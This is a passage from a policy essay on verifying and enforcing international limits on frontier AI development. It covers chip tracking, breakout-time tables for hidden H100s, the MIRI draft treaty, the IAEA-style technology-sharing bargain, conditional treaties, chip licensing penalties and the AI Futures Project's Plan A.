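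New chips are the easiest to track. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the memory they need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. Starting at a handful of factories, inspectors could follow each chip to the data centre where it ends up.

Checking what known chips are doing is harder. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys the methods and roughly estimates how feasible they are and how much development they need. Inspectors could start counting the chips in declared data centres almost at once, and install cameras to make sure none leave. Interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers also require no new technology.

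Chips that train a large model together exchange enormous amounts of data, while chips that answer users' questions send out little more than text. Inspectors could therefore limit large training runs by letting groups of 128 chips communicate freely among themselves but restricting their connection to everything else. This method is promising and would need only minor changes to existing equipment.

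Another approach is to attach a secure processor to each AI chip. The processor could record what is in the chip's memory and compare it with the work the owner declared. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

Most other ways to verify compliance needed years of research when they were assessed. Chips that report their location would have to be secure enough to stop an owner from extracting the secret key that identifies each chip. Inspectors could re-run a sample of a country's declared training to see whether the results match, but only in a data centre that both governments trust not to leak secrets.

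Later work tries to reduce the need for that trust. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) proposes devices, vetted by both sides, that log a random sample of the traffic between servers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives a schematic design for recording that traffic without a processor that both governments trust. The record would show what the chips did, but inspectors would still have to decide whether the treaty allowed it.

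Hidden chips are the main weakness. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, of which researchers using public information had traced 15.7 million to an owner. They think about a million might remain unaccounted for after more tracing. Satellites can reliably spot a data centre with the computing power of about 10,000 H100s (Nvidia chips that researchers use as a unit of computing), because its cooling plant is unusual for a building of that size. The coolers for 1,000 chips look like those of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

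The 10,000 figure comes from a single study of public images. Intelligence agencies may be better at finding chips, but a state that tried to hide its chips could make them harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out secret sites with between 10,000 and 100,000 chips.

### An agreement led by Washington and Beijing

The most detailed proposal is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues). It would have the United States and China lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, monitor those above 10^22, and restrict research into better training methods. People could keep using today's AI.

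Under their full draft treaty (2025), a developer would show its code and data to a technical body before a monitored run began, and an American and a Chinese inspector would both have to approve the run in person. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored facility. The two governments would form an executive council in which each had a veto. The head of the technical body could tighten the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

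The time that hidden chips would need to break a cap helps explain the 16-chip limit. The table below gives new calculations of that time, assuming that the chips run at full rated speed, which real training doesn't reach. Scher and colleagues propose a cap of 10^24 operations, and two of the other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would set it at 10^27.

| Hidden H100s | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Time to reach 10^27 operations |
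|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 2,000 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 4 months |

A secret site too small for satellites to spot could exceed the stricter cap in about a day. That would not give a state a decisive lead, because companies have already released models trained with four or five times as much computation as the cap allows. The cap is low enough that a state could exceed it several times over before becoming dangerous. The looser cap is much easier to verify but allows far more powerful systems.

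Scher and colleagues would respond to open violations with diplomacy and sanctions at first, leaving room for stronger measures. Unlike Baruch's plan for atomic weapons, theirs keeps the great powers' veto. This should make it easier for those powers to join, but none could use the council to punish another, so each would have to rely on its own spies and ability to respond.

The proposal is weakest in what it offers the leading state. Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would give up its technological lead, which they think would last about six months if it paused alone. They argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction makes this worthwhile. A government that doesn't believe in that risk has no reason to sign, and they say neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough in mid-2025. They suggest starting with transparency measures and adding limits as political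 support grows.

### Sharing technology in return for restraint

Stafford and Trager's bargain offers more to a country in the lead. They named it after the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which helps countries with civilian nuclear power under a treaty that forbids most of them to build weapons. *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft from 2022, models two countries that add to their knowledge of AI one discovery at a time. Any discovery could bring transformative AI, and research by either country can cause accidents that hurt both.

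Under the bargain, only the leader does research. Each time it makes a discovery, it gives the follower an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. The leader is sure to reach advanced AI first, and the follower gets useful technology without paying for the research. If the leader stops sharing or the follower starts its own research, both go back to racing.

Sharing technology with a rival would work better than paying it to stay out of the race. A leader that paid would eventually be so far ahead that the rival could no longer threaten to race, and the leader would then stop paying. The rival would expect this and refuse the deal. Shared technology keeps the rival close enough for its threat to remain believable. Stafford and Trager also find that the bargain can survive imperfect monitoring, and they expect that hiring and purchases would reveal a large secret programme.

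However, the bargain works only in some conditions. In one of their examples, where the stakes are high and ordinary AI progress is fairly valuable, it works only if the follower is exactly two discoveries behind. A follower one discovery behind prefers to race because it might win, and a leader ahead by three or more sees no need to share. When ordinary AI is valuable enough, the bargain fails at any gap, because the follower wants to do its own research anyway and the leader doesn't want to give its discoveries away. AI products are already valuable, so the United States and China may well be in this situation.

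The follower also has to accept that its rival will build transformative AI first, which is what Beijing would fear most. Stafford and Trager point out that about 40 countries could build nuclear weapons and only nine have. But many of the others are protected by an ally's nuclear weapons, and China has no such ally in AI. The bargain also doesn't stop the leader from losing control of what it builds, though a leader without a rival close behind could take more care.

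### Treaties that wait for a trigger

A treaty can also be written to take effect only once rival states have all joined. The limits then apply to all of them or none, so the treaty never binds a state to hold back while a rival races, which is the state's worst outcome in the prisoner's dilemma. This helps persuade states to join, but it doesn't protect them from a rival that joins and then cheats.

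The condition can also stop a treaty from ever taking effect. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests takes effect only if 44 named countries ratify it. Thirty years later it is still not in force, and the United States and China are among those that haven't ratified it. For a cap on AI, the list of required countries could start with those two, since no other country is close to the frontier.

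Governments could instead sign a cap that takes effect when AI reaches a defined danger threshold, such as being able to do AI research without people. They would give up little by signing while that seemed remote, and the slow ratification process would be finished before the cap was needed. But someone has to report that AI has reached the threshold, and the company or government with the most advanced system would know first and have the strongest reason to hide it.

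Scher and colleagues think it is unsafe to wait for a trigger before limits take effect, because researchers can't reliably predict when a system will become dangerous. Once a developer has trained a system that could do catastrophic harm, inspectors have to control every copy of it as well as the training of new models. An early trigger based on the amount of computation would be easier to check, though computation is only a rough guide to danger. Any trigger would also take effect just when the leader in the race had learned how valuable the technology was. France and Germany refused to renew the ban on bombing from the air at that same stage.

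### Penalties for outsiders and cheats

Like the Montreal Protocol, an AI agreement could cut off trade with countries that stay out. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow only members to own or operate AI chips that might lead to superintelligence without supervision, and members would stop selling chips and chip-making machines to everyone else. Most countries can't make advanced chips themselves, so this penalty could persuade them to join. Scher and colleagues estimate that an agreement between the United States and China alone would hold for only a couple of years before another country caught up.

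Denying new chips to states that stay outside an agreement or break it would do much less to restrain the two leading powers. They would be leading the agreement, so neither would stay outside it, and if one of them cheated, it would still have millions of chips. China has also been building its own chip industry for years, partly because of American export controls.

A penalty built into the chips would work faster. Some proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare use chips that run only while they hold a valid licence, or that someone can switch off remotely. If licences lasted a month, a cheater's chips would stop working long before a year-long breakout succeeded. The difficulty is deciding who issues the licences. If both governments had to approve each one, either could shut down the other's data centres during a quarrel over tariffs. Older chips don't have the necessary security,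 and a state could keep some for a secret project.

### Building it together

If the two governments developed AGI together, neither could lose the race to the other. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, states accept a pause more readily as the winner's advantage shrinks, and joint ownership would reduce that advantage. Gan's simulation gives another reason to keep cooperating after a pause. When both countries pause for two years, the risk of catastrophe falls to 7 per cent if the first country to finish makes the world safe for everyone. If the other country instead carries on with its own less careful programme, the risk is 79 per cent, almost the same as if both had raced throughout.

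Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, partly explains what could hold states to an AI agreement. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and resume in 2040. Companies keep their own projects but train only in audited data centres and open their research to one another. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the goal as a "verified slowdown" in which companies in several countries develop AI slowly. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the plan, offers it as a proposal and not a prediction, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026).

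Openness makes dangerous work harder to hide, but it also reduces the leader's advantage. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* argues that the United States would lose much of its lead over China. A joint project would have the same drawback, since each country's scientists would take home what they learned and could use it if the partnership broke up. American law also hinders such cooperation. Since 2011, Congress has barred NASA from working directly with China without special approval, and an AI project would be far more sensitive than most space research.

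Scher and colleagues don't think a joint project would be safe now, because nobody, including an international body, knows how to make superintelligence follow human intentions. They would allow an internationally monitored project only later, as one of the conditions for lifting the limits they propose.

### Secret projects and better algorithms

Supporters of Plan A accept that a state might run a secret project but argue that it would be too small to win. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, whose author contributed some of the plan's text, estimates that governments could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. If that applied to the 20.2 million chips in the earlier count, about 300,000 would stay hidden. *Additional research for Plan A* gives a median estimate of 1.5 million H100 equivalents for a secret project in the plan's scenario, before allowing for the chance of detection.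 The scenario assumes about 200 million worldwide by 2029, so the secret project would have less than 1 per cent of the total.

Better algorithms weaken this reply. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run that needs 10,000 H100s today would need about 41 in five years and less than one in 15 years. Some advances also come suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was alone worth about two years of ordinary progress.

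Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research as well as computation. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, few enough for intelligence agencies to follow and inspectors to interview. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 methods that might help, grouped by whether they target secret projects, declared laboratories, known chips or the wider spread of the technology. Scher and colleagues rank the methods only by informal judgement, and nobody has tried them together. Counting researchers will also reveal less as AI systems do more of the research.

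Plan A instead proposes that progress during the slowdown come mainly from adding chips, because a secret project can copy a published algorithm but not a data centre. This would keep secret projects behind, but it would also increase the stock of computing power, which shortens breakout time in Gan's model.

### Leaving an agreement

A state can also withdraw openly, as Canada did from the Kyoto Protocol. For an AI treaty, the length of the notice period matters less than whether inspections and limits continue until it ends. If they do, the rival has as much time to prepare as the state that is leaving, which gains no surprise. If the state expels the inspectors on the day it gives notice, its rival gets little more than a warning.

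Tom Davidson, a researcher who writes about rapid AI progress, has criticised Plan A for piling up "dry tinder", because its rules would keep a vast number of chips out of research but able to switch to it quickly if the agreement collapsed. *Plan A* suggests further work on a version that limits chips instead of algorithms, which would also be easier to enforce. Scher and colleagues considered dismantling existing chips and the factories that make them, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided to keep the chips so that people could go on using today's AI.

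However, dismantling chips would make secret cheating more dangerous. In Gan's model, each country complies partly because the other could restart its own programme. A country that had scrapped its data centres could not respond quickly to a rival that had hidden some. Letting both sides keep a limited number of chips, under equal inspection, might preserve the threat of restarting while making a sudden collapse of the agreement less dangerous than if they kept all their chips.

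### What could be ready in time

How soon AGI arrives determines which of these devices governments could use. The table gives a rough judgement, based on the research times above and the about six years that arms agreements have typically taken.

| Device | AGI in 2 years | AGI in 5 years | AGI in 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Inspectors, cameras, satellites and perhaps limits on data traffic | Also secure processors on chips and devices that record traffic | Better equipment, but dangerous training may need few chips |
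| A US-China cap | A first stage, such as exchanging chip counts | Possible if talks start soon | Possible if limits on research also hold |
| Technology sharing | Possible through looser export controls | Possible if the gap suits both sides | Hard to plan, because the gap will change |
| Conditional treaty | A signed text, but probably not ratification | Possible | Possible, but the trigger may need rewriting |
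| Chip penalties | Existing export controls | Also licences built into new chips | Weaker if more countries make advanced chips |
| Joint development | Very unlikely | Perhaps joint safety research | Possible |

If AGI were two years away, governments would have to rely on physical access because the verification technology wouldn't be ready. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors in data centres can often do the work of devices that engineers haven't finished. But each of the two governments would have to let the other's inspectors into its most valuable buildings, which takes more trust than relying on devices, and they would have had less time to build that trust. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) finds that early research could make later agreements cheaper and less of a security risk. Much of that research could start without a treaty, and a government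 that never signed one could still use the results to enforce its own laws.

If AGI were 15 years away, engineers could probably finish most of the equipment needed to verify an agreement. But if algorithms kept improving at their recent rate, an agreement that tracked only large clusters of chips would fail well before the 15 years were up. The two governments would need to control research early, when the danger still seemed remote and a ban on it would be hardest to justify to their own scientists.
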